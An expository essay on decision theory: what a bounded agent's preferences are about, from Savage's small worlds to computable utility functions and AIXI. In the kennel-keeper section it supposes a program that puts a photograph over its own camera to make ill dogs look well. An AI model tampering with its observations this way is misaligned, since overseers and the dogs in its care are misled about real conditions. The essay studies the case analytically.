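# What a bounded agent's preferences can be about: complete world-states, partial descriptions or internal models

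## Expected utility, bounded agents and the possible objects of preference

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it chooses. Its standard form, expected-utility theory, covers choices whose results are uncertain. The agent ranks the possible results, usually called "outcomes", judges how probable each one is under each option, and takes the option whose outcomes are best on average. Defining an outcome is harder than calculating the average, especially for an agent whose memory is too small to hold a description of the whole world.

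### The formula and the axioms

Suppose an option leads to one of several outcomes, O₁, O₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Decision theorists call such an option a lottery. Write u(O) for the utility of an outcome, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of a lottery L is then

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … = Σₖ pₖ·u(Oₖ)

The utilities come from the agent's preferences between lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. On a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4 if the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would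 be at 4, and the traveller's ranking of lotteries would stay the same.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences fit the formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is as good as B. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the same third lottery does not change which of them the agent prefers.

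They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Philosophers have argued over the axioms ever since. A common defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences would accept one by one, but that together leave it with a sure loss.

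The theorem starts from "a finite set of outcomes" and places no other condition on the set. Its members could be sums of money, holidays, pictures on a screen or complete histories of the universe. The proof works for any of these, so it gives no reason to choose one kind of outcome over another as the object of preference.

Yet the choice of outcomes can decide whether an agent satisfies the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn at random. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. When the choice is between 33 tickets for $2,500 and 34 tickets for $2,400, with nothing on all the rest, many of the same people choose the $2,500. The two choices differ only in what the last 66 tickets pay, and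 within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options, so switching violates independence. But suppose that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings a regret that ordinary bad luck does not. Then "nothing, with regret" and "nothing" are different outcomes, and listing them separately removes the conflict with independence, even though the person and the choices are the same.

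### Savage's states, acts and consequences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have given probabilities. Most real choices do not, and the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to agents that must supply their own probabilities. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". A consequence, Savage's word for an outcome, is "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state.

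In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

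The expected utility of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of the probability of s times the utility of what f yields in s: U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s)). Suppose, for illustration, that a six-egg omelet is worth 10, a five-egg omelet 7 and no omelet 0, and that having a saucer to wash subtracts 1. If the cook is 90 per cent sure that the sixth egg is good, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 9.0 and breaking it into the saucer 8.7. At 80 per cent, the bowl's expected utility is 8.0 and the saucer's is 8.4, so the saucer is the better choice. Savage proved that if preferences among acts satisfy a further set of axioms, they determine both the agent's probabilities for states and, up to the choice of zero and unit, its utilities for consequences.

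In this scheme, an agent has beliefs about states and desires about consequences. Savage allowed consequences to involve money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. They might be called "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world", which would make them more like experiences than facts about external objects. The "world" can be anything from one brown egg to the entire history of the universe, but for practical purposes Savage recommended small worlds suited to the problem.

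Dietrich (2018) points out in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* that Savage's axioms force the agent to distinguish infinitely many states but require only two outcomes. Under the far more demanding informal ideal, outcomes should capture everything that ultimately matters, and states should capture everything that influences the outcomes of actions. Real agents fall short of this ideal by overlooking some possibilities and failing to distinguish others. A planner siting a nuclear plant on an island, for example, may never think of a tsunami, or may think of one without considering whether it would come from the east or the west.

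### How far a bounded agent falls short

A bounded agent is one with limited memory, computing time and information, which includes every agent with a body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* lists the human limits as senses of finite resolution, limited processing speed and faulty recall. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak called this condition the "finitary predicament". The economist Herbert Simon had already started a research programme on it in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts that Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have.

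In a toy world made up entirely of independent yes-or-no facts, each extra fact doubles the number of world-states, that is, complete descriptions of the world at one moment. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot with opinions on 50 such facts, "an absurdly small number", which already makes 2⁵⁰ states, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Ten facts about each of thirty dogs make 300 facts and 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2×10⁹⁰. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the universe could register about 10⁹⁰ bits, so a table with one bit for each of those states would use all of that capacity. His estimate rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information, but a table for 400 facts would exceed even that.

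World histories, which describe the world completely from beginning to end, are even more numerous. In the textbook's example, a world with 100 possible states at each of ten successive moments has 10²⁰ possible histories.

These figures count the entries in a table, but an agent need not store its ranking as a table. A short rule such as "the more healthy dogs, the better" ranks all 2×10⁹⁰ states, with many ties. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a smaller saving of the same kind. If the robot cares about only 20 of its 50 facts, it needs about a million utilities instead of a quadrillion, and if each of those 20 facts adds its own amount to the total regardless of the others, it needs 40. But to apply a rule to a complete world-state, the agent would need a full description of that state, which a bounded agent never has. In practice it will look only at the part about the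 dogs. Much of the dispute is about whether it then still has preferences about complete states.

### The keeper and its dogs

A hypothetical program, the keeper, runs a kennel. It can fill bowls, open doors and telephone a vet. It sees the dogs only through a camera that it can move, and it runs on one ordinary computer. It prefers that the dogs be well. At least five things could be the object of that preference.

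The keeper could rank world-states, each of which includes the condition of every dog's kidneys and the temperature on Neptune, even if the keeper is indifferent to Neptune. It could rank world histories, in which case it matters how the dogs got to where they are. It could rank partial states, such as "every dog is well tonight", which fix some features of the world and leave the rest open. It could rank its inputs, which are the camera's images. Or it could rank the values of variables in its internal model, which represents how the world produces those images. One such variable might be a health score for each dog, which is latent because the keeper infers it and never observes it directly.

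Three cases show how these possible objects of preference differ. In the first, a dog has early kidney disease but looks fine on camera and has a high health score in the model. In the second, the keeper knows that a dog is ill and puts a photograph of healthy dogs in front of the camera. In the third, every dog is well tonight after three weeks of illness.

| What the keeper ranks | Hidden kidney disease | Photograph over the lens | Well tonight, ill before |
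|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's world-state | bad | bad | fine |
| The world history | bad | bad | bad |
| The partial state "every dog is well tonight" | bad | bad | fine |
| Tonight's inputs | fine | fine | fine |
| Tonight's health scores in the model | fine | bad | fine |

World-states and partial states get the same verdicts, as they should when the keeper cares only about tonight's dogs, though a world-state specifies more than a partial state. The health scores and the images get different verdicts in the photograph case, because a keeper that knows about the photograph learns nothing from it about the dogs. The health scores also differ from the dogs' actual health wherever the model is wrong.

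The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* contains a more formal sorting. It assumes a sharp boundary between agent and environment, "Cartesian" after Descartes's split between mind and matter. The state of the environment produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state leads to an action, and the action changes the environment. That loop contains four kinds of thing, and a utility function can attach to any of them:

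- Environmental states: a machine that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible.
- Observations: a video-game player that values the sight of a high score.
- Internal states: a "happiness bot" that cares only about being happy.
- Actions: a "twitch bot" that just wants to twitch.

In this scheme, the keeper's inputs are observations, and its health scores are among its internal states. The essay groups world-states, histories and partial states together under the environment. Preferences can also be about actions, in which case a keeper would value filling the bowls whether or not any dog ate. They can also be mixed, as when a person wants good results but will not lie to get them.

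The distinction between observations and environmental states matters only because cameras lose information. Many conditions of the kennel, including the kidney disease, produce the same image as other conditions. If every condition produced a different image, a preference about images would be interchangeable with a preference about the kennel.

Watching what an agent does seldom settles its type. In the essay's example, Alice cares about the real world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual one. An observer could equally describe her as caring only about observations and intensely disliking the observation of going in. Behaviour is more informative in some cases. In a world that consists of a single switch, an agent that prefers one position will leave the switch there, so one that keeps toggling it must value something else. Usually the best an observer can do is pick the simplest description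 that fits, which for Alice is a preference about the environment. A keeper that has not yet discovered it can fool its own camera is a harder case, since it will look after the dogs in the same way whether it values dogs or pictures of dogs. The boundary between agent and environment is also a convenience, "part of the map, not the territory" in the essay's words, since the keeper's computer is itself an object in the kennel.

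### Two meanings of "realisable", and four positions

A preference is realisable if a bounded agent could hold it and act on it. In learning theory, "realisability" is instead the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses a learner considers. "Well-specified" is a clearer term for a model class that meets this assumption.

An agent can have either without the other. Suppose none of the keeper's hypotheses allows for illnesses that do not show on camera. Its model class is then not well-specified, yet it can still prefer high health scores to low ones and act accordingly. Conversely, the true world might be among its hypotheses while its supposed preference depended on details of world history that it could never work out. A well-specified model is also a demanding requirement for a bounded agent. The keeper is part of the world, so a complete hypothesis about the world would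 have to include the keeper and all of its hypotheses.

There are four main positions on what a bounded agent's preferences are about. The first is that they range over complete world-states or histories, and that the agent's limits affect only how well it satisfies them. The second is that they range over propositions and partial states, so the keeper can rank "the dogs are fed" above its denial without ranking the complete worlds in which either is true. The third, the internal-model view, is that the keeper ranks values of the latent variables in its own model, because it has access to the world only through that model. The fourth is that coherence, which means satisfying the axioms, leaves the question open, because an agent can satisfy them whichever of these things it ranks.

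## The view that preferences range over complete world-states or histories

On the first of the four positions, an agent's preferences come from a utility function that takes a complete description of the world and returns a number. These preferences can be about things the agent will never experience, as when a person plants an oak for great-grandchildren. One forum post, *[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, describes the function as "defined over entire world histories". Histories are more general than final states, since a ranking of final states is a ranking of histories that ignores everything before the end. According to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, most traditional agents assign utility to the environment, and so do some people, such as utilitarians who do not value themselves.

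### Caring about what one will never observe

The opposing argument is that you can only choose between anticipated experiences, because the outside world affects your decisions only through the state of your mind. If so, someone who would die to save others must expect enough satisfaction in their last few moments to outweigh the rest of the life they would have had.

Peter de Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, considered this psychologically unrealistic and also identified a mistake in the logic. To choose a plan, you imagine the futures it could lead to. Each future contains an imagined you, and you could score the future by that person's pleasure minus pain. You could just as well score it by how many people are alive in it, or how many of them have ice cream cones. Although all this scoring happens inside your head, you can score any part of the imagined future.

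A reader's comment on the essay gives a test case in which your best friend is dying and there are two pills. If your friend swallows pill A, he recovers, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. If you swallow pill B, he dies, but you will believe that he is well and living on another planet, and hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. The commenter expected people to choose pill A, which would make little sense if they wanted only pleasant experience.

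Another commenter objected that an agent has access only to its senses and internal state, so any function of the world it can calculate is a function of its perceptions. This is right about calculation. But when you choose between the pills, you predict both that your friend will live and that you will think him dead, and you act on the prediction about your friend. As with Alice and the virtual world, an observer could still attribute the choice to a dislike of certain experiences, but that explanation is strained.

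The pills are evidence that people care about more than their experiences, but not that they rank complete worlds, because "my friend is alive" is a partial state. The case for ranking complete worlds is that almost any partial state can look bad once you learn the rest. Your friend might be alive and in constant pain, so ranking "alive" above "dead" involves a guess about the unstated details. A complete history has no unstated details, so nothing further could change its value. The value of a partial state is then the average value of the histories that contain it, weighted by their probabilities.

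### Comparing acts without evaluating worlds

A bounded agent never has a complete history to evaluate. But to choose between two acts, it only has to compare them, and it can ignore anything that would be the same under both.

Suppose the keeper cares about a million dogs, most of which it will never see, and its utility function adds up a score from 0 to 10 for each of them:

U(w) = u₁(w) + u₂(w) + … + u₁₀₀₀₀₀₀(w)

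One dog in the kennel is ill, and the keeper can call the vet tonight or wait until morning. A visit tonight would leave the sick dog with a score of 8. Waiting gives it an even chance of 8 or 2, which averages 5. The visit would also wake the dogs on either side and cut their scores from 8 to 7.

| Expected score | Call tonight | Wait until morning |
|---|---|---|
| Sick dog | 8 | 5 |
| Dog on the left | 7 | 8 |
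| Dog on the right | 7 | 8 |
| The other 999,997 dogs | S | S |
| Total | S + 22 | S + 21 |

The keeper can work out that calling is better by 1 from just three of the million terms, without knowing S. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so the method works even when the dogs' fortunes are correlated. In programming, computing only what is needed is called lazy evaluation, and the researcher John Wentworth uses the idea in an account of preferences about internal models.

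The example works because the scores add. A keeper that wanted the unhappiest of the million dogs to be as happy as possible would need facts about all the others to know whether any of these three was the unhappiest. The example also assumes that the call doesn't change the other dogs' prospects. In reality, a vet who drives to the kennel is unavailable elsewhere, and over the years the small effects of one journey could reach thousands of dogs. The keeper has to assume that those effects cancel out on average, which is usually a guess.

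### A utility function outside the agent

A more radical answer takes the utility function out of the agent altogether. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe an agent as a program l running on a machine M. The program receives inputs from an environment E and sends back actions, and together they drive the environment through a complete sequence of states. A utility function U gives that state history a number, which is the value of the program in that environment, V(l, M, E). If the designer is unsure which environment the program will face, its value is the average over the possible ones:

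V(l, M) = Σ p(E)·V(l, M, E)

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher value. Russell and Subramanian place the utility function U outside both the agent and its environment. U defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain a representation of it.

Bounded optimality differs from perfect rationality, which requires the best possible action at every moment, whether or not any program could find it in time. A chess program on an ordinary computer could in principle search every line to the end and choose the best move, but its clock would run out first. The bounded-optimal program is the one that scores the most points on average under tournament conditions.

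Their working example is a machine that sorts mail. It must read each address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives, or it jams. Suppose it has three procedures for choosing a bin, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A procedure's quality is the expected reward from following its advice. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time, which is the 5-second one if 6 seconds are available and the 7-second one if 8 are. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, running the procedures from fastest to slowest has an expected value of 0.25. There is a 50 per cent chance that only the 2-second procedure will have finished by the deadline, and a 30 per cent chance that the 5-second one will have finished too. The utility function determines which program is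 best, but a program that just runs the 5-second procedure contains no representation of that function.

This answers the objection that histories are too big to fit inside an agent, but the utility function is the designer's. The sorter has preferences about histories only in the sense that somebody judges it by them. The designer is a bounded agent too, so the same question arises about what the designer's preferences are about. The designer also can't try every program. In Russell and Subramanian's chess example, the computer has 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits, and the number of different programs that could fill it has about 20 million digits.

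### Demski's "reductive utility"

A more literal version of the first position has the agent compute the function itself. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, reconstructed this view in order to argue against it, and called it "reductive utility". It has three tenets:

1. The possibilities that a rational agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe. Each configuration is a world.
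2. A utility function from worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences.
3. That function is computable.

Demski warned that "there is a risk I'm striking at a straw man". He could not recall anyone explicitly defending the view outside conversations, though he expected that many people assume much of it.

The first tenet is that a world is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions about some basic stuff, such as particles or fields. The answers are logically independent and together settle everything. Demski compares this to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere", but allows an exception for facts about where in the universe one is.

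Under the second tenet, if the world consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the function has to contain a beauty-detector that works on quarks. The tenet also rules out uncertainty about value once all the physical facts are known, so any moral facts must follow from the physical ones.

People hold the third tenet because an agent seems unable to use a function it cannot evaluate. Demski did not find this convincing, and the examples of the sick dog and the mail sorter suggest that an agent could compare acts without evaluating worlds, or that the designer could use the function instead of the agent. Someone can therefore hold the first position without the third tenet. Those who keep the tenet have to accept a mathematical constraint.

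### Why a computable utility function must be continuous

A world w can be written as an infinite string of bits, each of which gives the answer to one of the basic questions. The function U is computable if there is a program that takes w and any positive tolerance ε, halts, and prints a number within ε of U(w).

Such a function must be continuous, meaning that for every world w and tolerance ε there is a number n such that all worlds with the same first n bits as w have a utility within ε of U(w).

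1. Run the program on w with tolerance ε/2. It halts and prints a number q that is within ε/2 of U(w).
2. Because it halted, it took finitely many steps and read finitely many bits. Choose n so that all of them lie within the first n.
3. Take any other world w′ with the same first n bits. The program reads the same bits, goes through the same steps and prints the same q.
4. The program must be right about w′ as well, so q is within ε/2 of U(w′).
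5. U(w) and U(w′) both lie within ε/2 of q, so they lie within ε of each other.

Although n could vary from world to world, for each tolerance a single n is enough for all of them. Suppose that for some tolerance it were not. Then for every n there would be a string of n bits after which the program still needs to read more. These strings form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each bit, so by Kőnig's lemma the tree contains an infinite path. That path is a world on which the program never halts, which contradicts the definition.

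*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) applies this stronger result to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Each objective scores infinite sequences of states and actions, and if the objective is computable, a program can calculate how many initial steps determine the score to within a given tolerance. For example, if each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and counts 0.9 times as much as the step before, the first 66 steps determine the total to within 0.01.

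They then prove that an agent can learn any computable objective, meaning that from finitely many samples it finds, with high probability, a close-to-optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions). Their method cuts every sequence at the calculated horizon, gives the whole score there as a single reward, and treats each possible history up to that point as a separate state. The last step can create a huge number of states. With 100 original states, 10 actions and a horizon of 20 steps, there are 10⁶⁰ full-length histories. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition of learnability, so an objective that is learnable in their sense can be infeasible to learn in practice.

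### The button that can always wait

Some preferences that are easy to state are not continuous. In Demski's example, your task is to press a button, on any day you like. You get 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. Putting it off one more day doesn't lower your payoff, but if you reason that way every day, you never press it and get −10.

A string can represent the world with one bit per day, where 1 means you press the button that day. Suppose a program could compute the utility of any such string to within 5. For the all-zero world, whose utility is −10, it must print a number between −15 and −5 after reading finitely many days, say 1,000. If you instead first press the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same thousand zeros and prints the same number, but the true utility is 10. So no program computes this function. Adding your source code to the string would not necessarily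 help, because no general method can determine from a program's code what it will eventually do.

The first tenet of reductive utility rules out repairing the example with an extra bit at the start that records whether you ever press the button. That bit would make the function trivial to compute, but it is not logically independent of the daily bits. The difficulty does disappear if the world is sure to end by a known date, because the program can then read the whole string.

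A defender of reductive utility could welcome the result, since it rules out a preference that leads to paradox. A computable substitute would make a press on day d worth −10 + 20 × 0.99ᵈ. After 299 days without a press, the utility is within 1 of −10 whatever happens next. But this is a different preference, because a first press on day 1,000 is now worth about −9.999, almost exactly as bad as never pressing.

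Demski thinks the original preference may be legitimate. His remedy is to attach values directly to propositions such as "I eventually press the button", which is a form of the second position. In a review of Demski's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions and thought it wiser to understand computable ones first.

The third tenet creates a more serious problem than the button puzzle suggests, because the best argument for the first position was that people care about things they never observe. If the universe is infinite, the preference that no dog anywhere ever starves has the same structure as the button puzzle. However many dogs a program has checked, the next one may be starving. A computable function can only approximate that preference, by giving less and less weight to dogs checked later.

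### Utilities over interaction histories

Continuity also affects whether a best course of action exists. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study this question for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses actions that maximise its expected reward. In place of the reward, Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous utility function over interaction histories, the sequences of the agent's actions and inputs.

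Different world histories can produce the same interaction history. For example, the keeper's interaction history can be the same in two worlds that differ only in whether a dog has hidden kidney disease. The theorems therefore do not directly apply to a keeper that cares about the kidneys themselves.

If the utility function is not continuous, there may be no optimal policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at step t, so acting at step 2 earns 0.5 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but never acting earns 0. This utility function is discontinuous because, as the action comes later, the histories approach the one in which the agent never acts, but their utilities approach 1 instead of 0. Because the agent has finitely many actions and possible inputs at each step, continuity is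 enough to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. It is not always necessary, since Demski's utility function is discontinuous and still has an optimal policy, which is to press the button at once.

An optimal policy can exist without being computable. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the value of the best policy is "lower semicomputable" if the utility function is non-negative and continuous, and both it and the agent's beliefs are lower semicomputable. A program can then print a rising series of estimates that converges on the value, but it can never determine how close an estimate is. The estimates are therefore little help in choosing between policies. If the current estimates for two policies are 0.6 and 0.5, either policy could have the higher value. Wyeth and Hutter add that the theorem does not directly improve on earlier results about approximating AIXI.

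The theorem also depends on how one interprets hypotheses that stop predicting. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, some of which predict the first part of a history and then run forever without predicting anything more. No algorithm can filter out all such programs, so the probabilities of the possible next inputs can add up to less than 1.

On the usual reading, the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies, so the agent needs utilities for histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead, meaning that something will happen next but the hypothesis doesn't specify what. The agent then considers every way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations and judges each policy by its worst case. Their computability theorem holds on the ignorance reading but can fail on the death reading, for instance when rewards can be negative.

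The two readings can disagree about what to do. In another of their examples, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 2 earns 2, but each use of action 2 carries a 1/2 chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. A reward at step t counts for 2⁻ᵗ of its face value. Always taking action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. On the death reading, the policy is worth

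2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so action 1 is better. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow a stop is a reward of 1 at every later step, because the example contains no lower reward. The agent can count on 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total, and it gets an extra 1 at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter remark only that the value is above 2/3. Their formula makes it 4/3, so now action 2 is better.

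Both calculations use the same environment and rewards, but only one includes histories that stop among those the agent ranks. If 0 had been a possible reward and no reward had been negative, the two readings would have agreed, because the worst continuation would have been no better than death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of dying, but they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

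### Utility functions without limits

All these calculations assume that the averages exist, but they may not exist if utilities can grow without limit. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved this first for a simple case in which an agent feeds numbers into an unknown function and cares about the outputs. The agent gives some probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen so far. For a computable utility function, the expected utilities then exist if and only if the utilities are bounded, meaning they stay between fixed lower and upper limits.

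De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents like AIXI, with a utility function over infinite sequences of inputs. The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. In one of de Blanc's examples, all programs are numbered, and the environment generated by program i has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If the utility function has no upper limit, and a program can find inputs that guarantee any given level of utility, then for each n some environment delivers inputs worth at least B(n) whatever the agent does. The minimum probability of these environments shrinks at a computable rate, so for infinitely many of them, probability times utility is at least 1. Expected utility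 is the sum of these products over all environments, so it cannot converge.

Since the agent's actions don't affect these environments, every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If the utility function also lacks a lower limit in the same way, the expected utility is always undefined. The agent then has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

The continuity proof limits when this applies. A camera can deliver only finitely many different images, and a continuous function on sequences drawn from a finite set is always bounded. Computable functions are continuous, so a keeper that ranked its camera images by a computable function would be safe. It would not be safe if it valued the number of days before a warning light first comes on, with a value of 0 if the light never does, because that function is unbounded and discontinuous at "never".

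De Blanc thought the most questionable assumption might be that utility depends on perceptions, as though people cared about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. He lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The theorem doesn't apply to a utility function over the world itself, although some extension of the argument might. Some uncomputable utility functions have no upper limit but still have a finite expected value, such as the length of the shortest program that generates the input sequence. The agent could also consider fewer environments.

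The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, for which the averages always exist. The keeper with a million dogs already has a bounded function, since its total cannot exceed 10 million. But if there were no limit on how many dogs there might be, a keeper could not give them all equal weight and keep its utilities bounded.

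## The view that preferences attach to propositions and partial states

When the keeper chose between calling the vet tonight and waiting until morning, it compared three dogs and ignored the other 999,997. The second of the four positions holds that a preference can always be a partial comparison like this one. The keeper ranks "the sick dog sees a vet tonight" above "the sick dog waits", and it need not rank the complete worlds in which these are true. Savage gave this view some support by restricting his theory to drastically simplified problems. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker went further, with a version of expected-utility theory in which agents rank only propositions.

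### Savage's small worlds

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". To follow the first in every case, you would have to choose one policy today for the rest of your life, with an instruction for every situation that might arise. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because people cannot do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. But the second proverb still requires some looking ahead, so you cut the problem down until you can survey all of it, and then apply his decision theory to this "small world". Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

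Savage's omelet problem is an example of a small world. Its two states, a good sixth egg and a rotten one, are partial because each leaves almost everything else open. Its consequences are incomplete too, since "a five-egg omelet" doesn't specify whether anyone is hungry. Because what follows from getting the omelet depends on facts that the small world omits, Savage treated a consequence in a small world as an act in the grand world, the world described completely. He doubted that anyone could name a consequence free of such uncertainty, and called the notion "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

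### When a finer description reverses the choice

In Savage's example, Jones can spend $1,000 on a convertible or a sedan, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain results. If Jones values the convertible at 8, the sedan at 7 and the money at 5 (invented figures), Jones buys the convertible.

But the convertible is more fragile, and only a long holiday somewhere warm would make up for that. Suppose the convertible is worth 10 with the holiday and 5 without, and the holiday is 30 per cent likely. Its expected value is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. The sedan is worth 7 either way, so Jones should buy it. Jones might also need cash because of an illness in the family. If there is a 20 per cent chance of that, and either car would then be worth 1 and the money 10, Jones should buy neither.

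| Option | Three certain results | Adding the holiday | Adding the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | **8** | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Sedan | 7 | **7** | 5.8 |
| Keep the $1,000 | 5 | 5 | **6** |

Jones's tastes are the same in every column. The original 8 was a wrong estimate of an average, and would have been right if the holiday were 60 per cent likely and no emergency possible. If Jones had started with 5.4, 5.8 and 6, the simplest description would have done no harm. But Jones has to think about holidays and illness to arrive at those numbers, and the small world was meant to leave them out. Nothing in the table shows that Jones can stop adding details, either. Savage also mentions inflation, and a strong enough fear of it would make a car the better purchase again.

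A small world can also give the wrong probabilities without being inconsistent. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer is 50 per cent likely, and that the convertible is worth 9 in a sunny summer and 3 in a dull one. A raffle ticket that wins the car if the summer is sunny is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is dull is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the prize is described only as "the convertible", with its average value of 6, these ticket values imply that the probability of sun is 4.5/6, or 75 per cent. Anyone who relied on that figure would accept a bet that pays $100 if the summer is sunny and costs $150 if it is dull, for an expected gain of $37.50. At Jones's actual probability of 50 per cent, the bet loses $25 on average.

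Savage called a small world that satisfies his axioms but yields the wrong probabilities a pseudo-microcosm. His own example uses the points of a square, but the probabilities go wrong for the same reason, which is that the value of the prize varies with the event that decides who wins it. Numbered tickets drawn from a drum avoid this problem because the numbers don't affect how much anyone enjoys a car. Savage thought the risk of being fooled was remote, but he could find no way to test for it without taking the grand world seriously, and he regarded that as "ground for caution".

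### How an agent gets its small world

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that most economists have dropped the restriction to small worlds without noticing its purpose. Savage's axioms require only that an agent's decisions be consistent with one another. Real judgements seldom are at first, so the agent has to revise them, which Binmore calls "massaging". The agent imagines every piece of news it could receive, works out what it would intuitively believe in each case, and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. Savage similarly revised his own choices in Allais's problem after Allais showed him that they were inconsistent.

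Once the massaging is finished, a single set of starting probabilities reproduces all the adjusted judgements. The agent then needs Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, only to avoid memorising them. This works if the agent can consider every possible surprise in advance, so Binmore confines the theory to small worlds. The massaging is partly Binmore's reconstruction, since Savage's passage about the proverbs describes planning one's acts, not revising imagined beliefs. But both tasks become impossible as the number of contingencies grows.

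The statistician Glenn Shafer questioned how much authority a finished expected-utility calculation has. Experiments show that people often violate Savage's axioms, and the usual reply is that the axioms describe how people ought to choose. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) answered that Savage's argument for this claim relies on factual assumptions that the experiments refute. On Shafer's account, people construct both their preferences and their small worlds, so an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance. The analogy may be close or poor, and sometimes a different argument is better.

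Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, argues that people cannot have a coherent standard that covers everything they could care about. Instead, they put together beliefs, desires and preferences for each problem, relative to the goal they have adopted for it. If so, their small-world ranking does not approximate a ranking of complete worlds, because they have no such ranking.

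Jones's case poses a problem for this account. Someone who believes in a ranking of worlds can say that buying the convertible was a mistake because 8 was not the average over the worlds in which Jones owns one. Shafer and Kim can say that the finer model is the better argument because it includes something that matters to Jones. But they then need an account of what already matters to Jones before Jones builds the model.

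Theories that require complete descriptions have trouble with everyday decisions. In David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause, the agent weighs complete hypotheses about how everything it cares about depends on what it does. According to *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), the philosopher James Joyce considered Lewis's formulation inadequate because it does not apply to the small-world decisions that people actually face. The article proposes a variant that uses causal models to handle these decisions.

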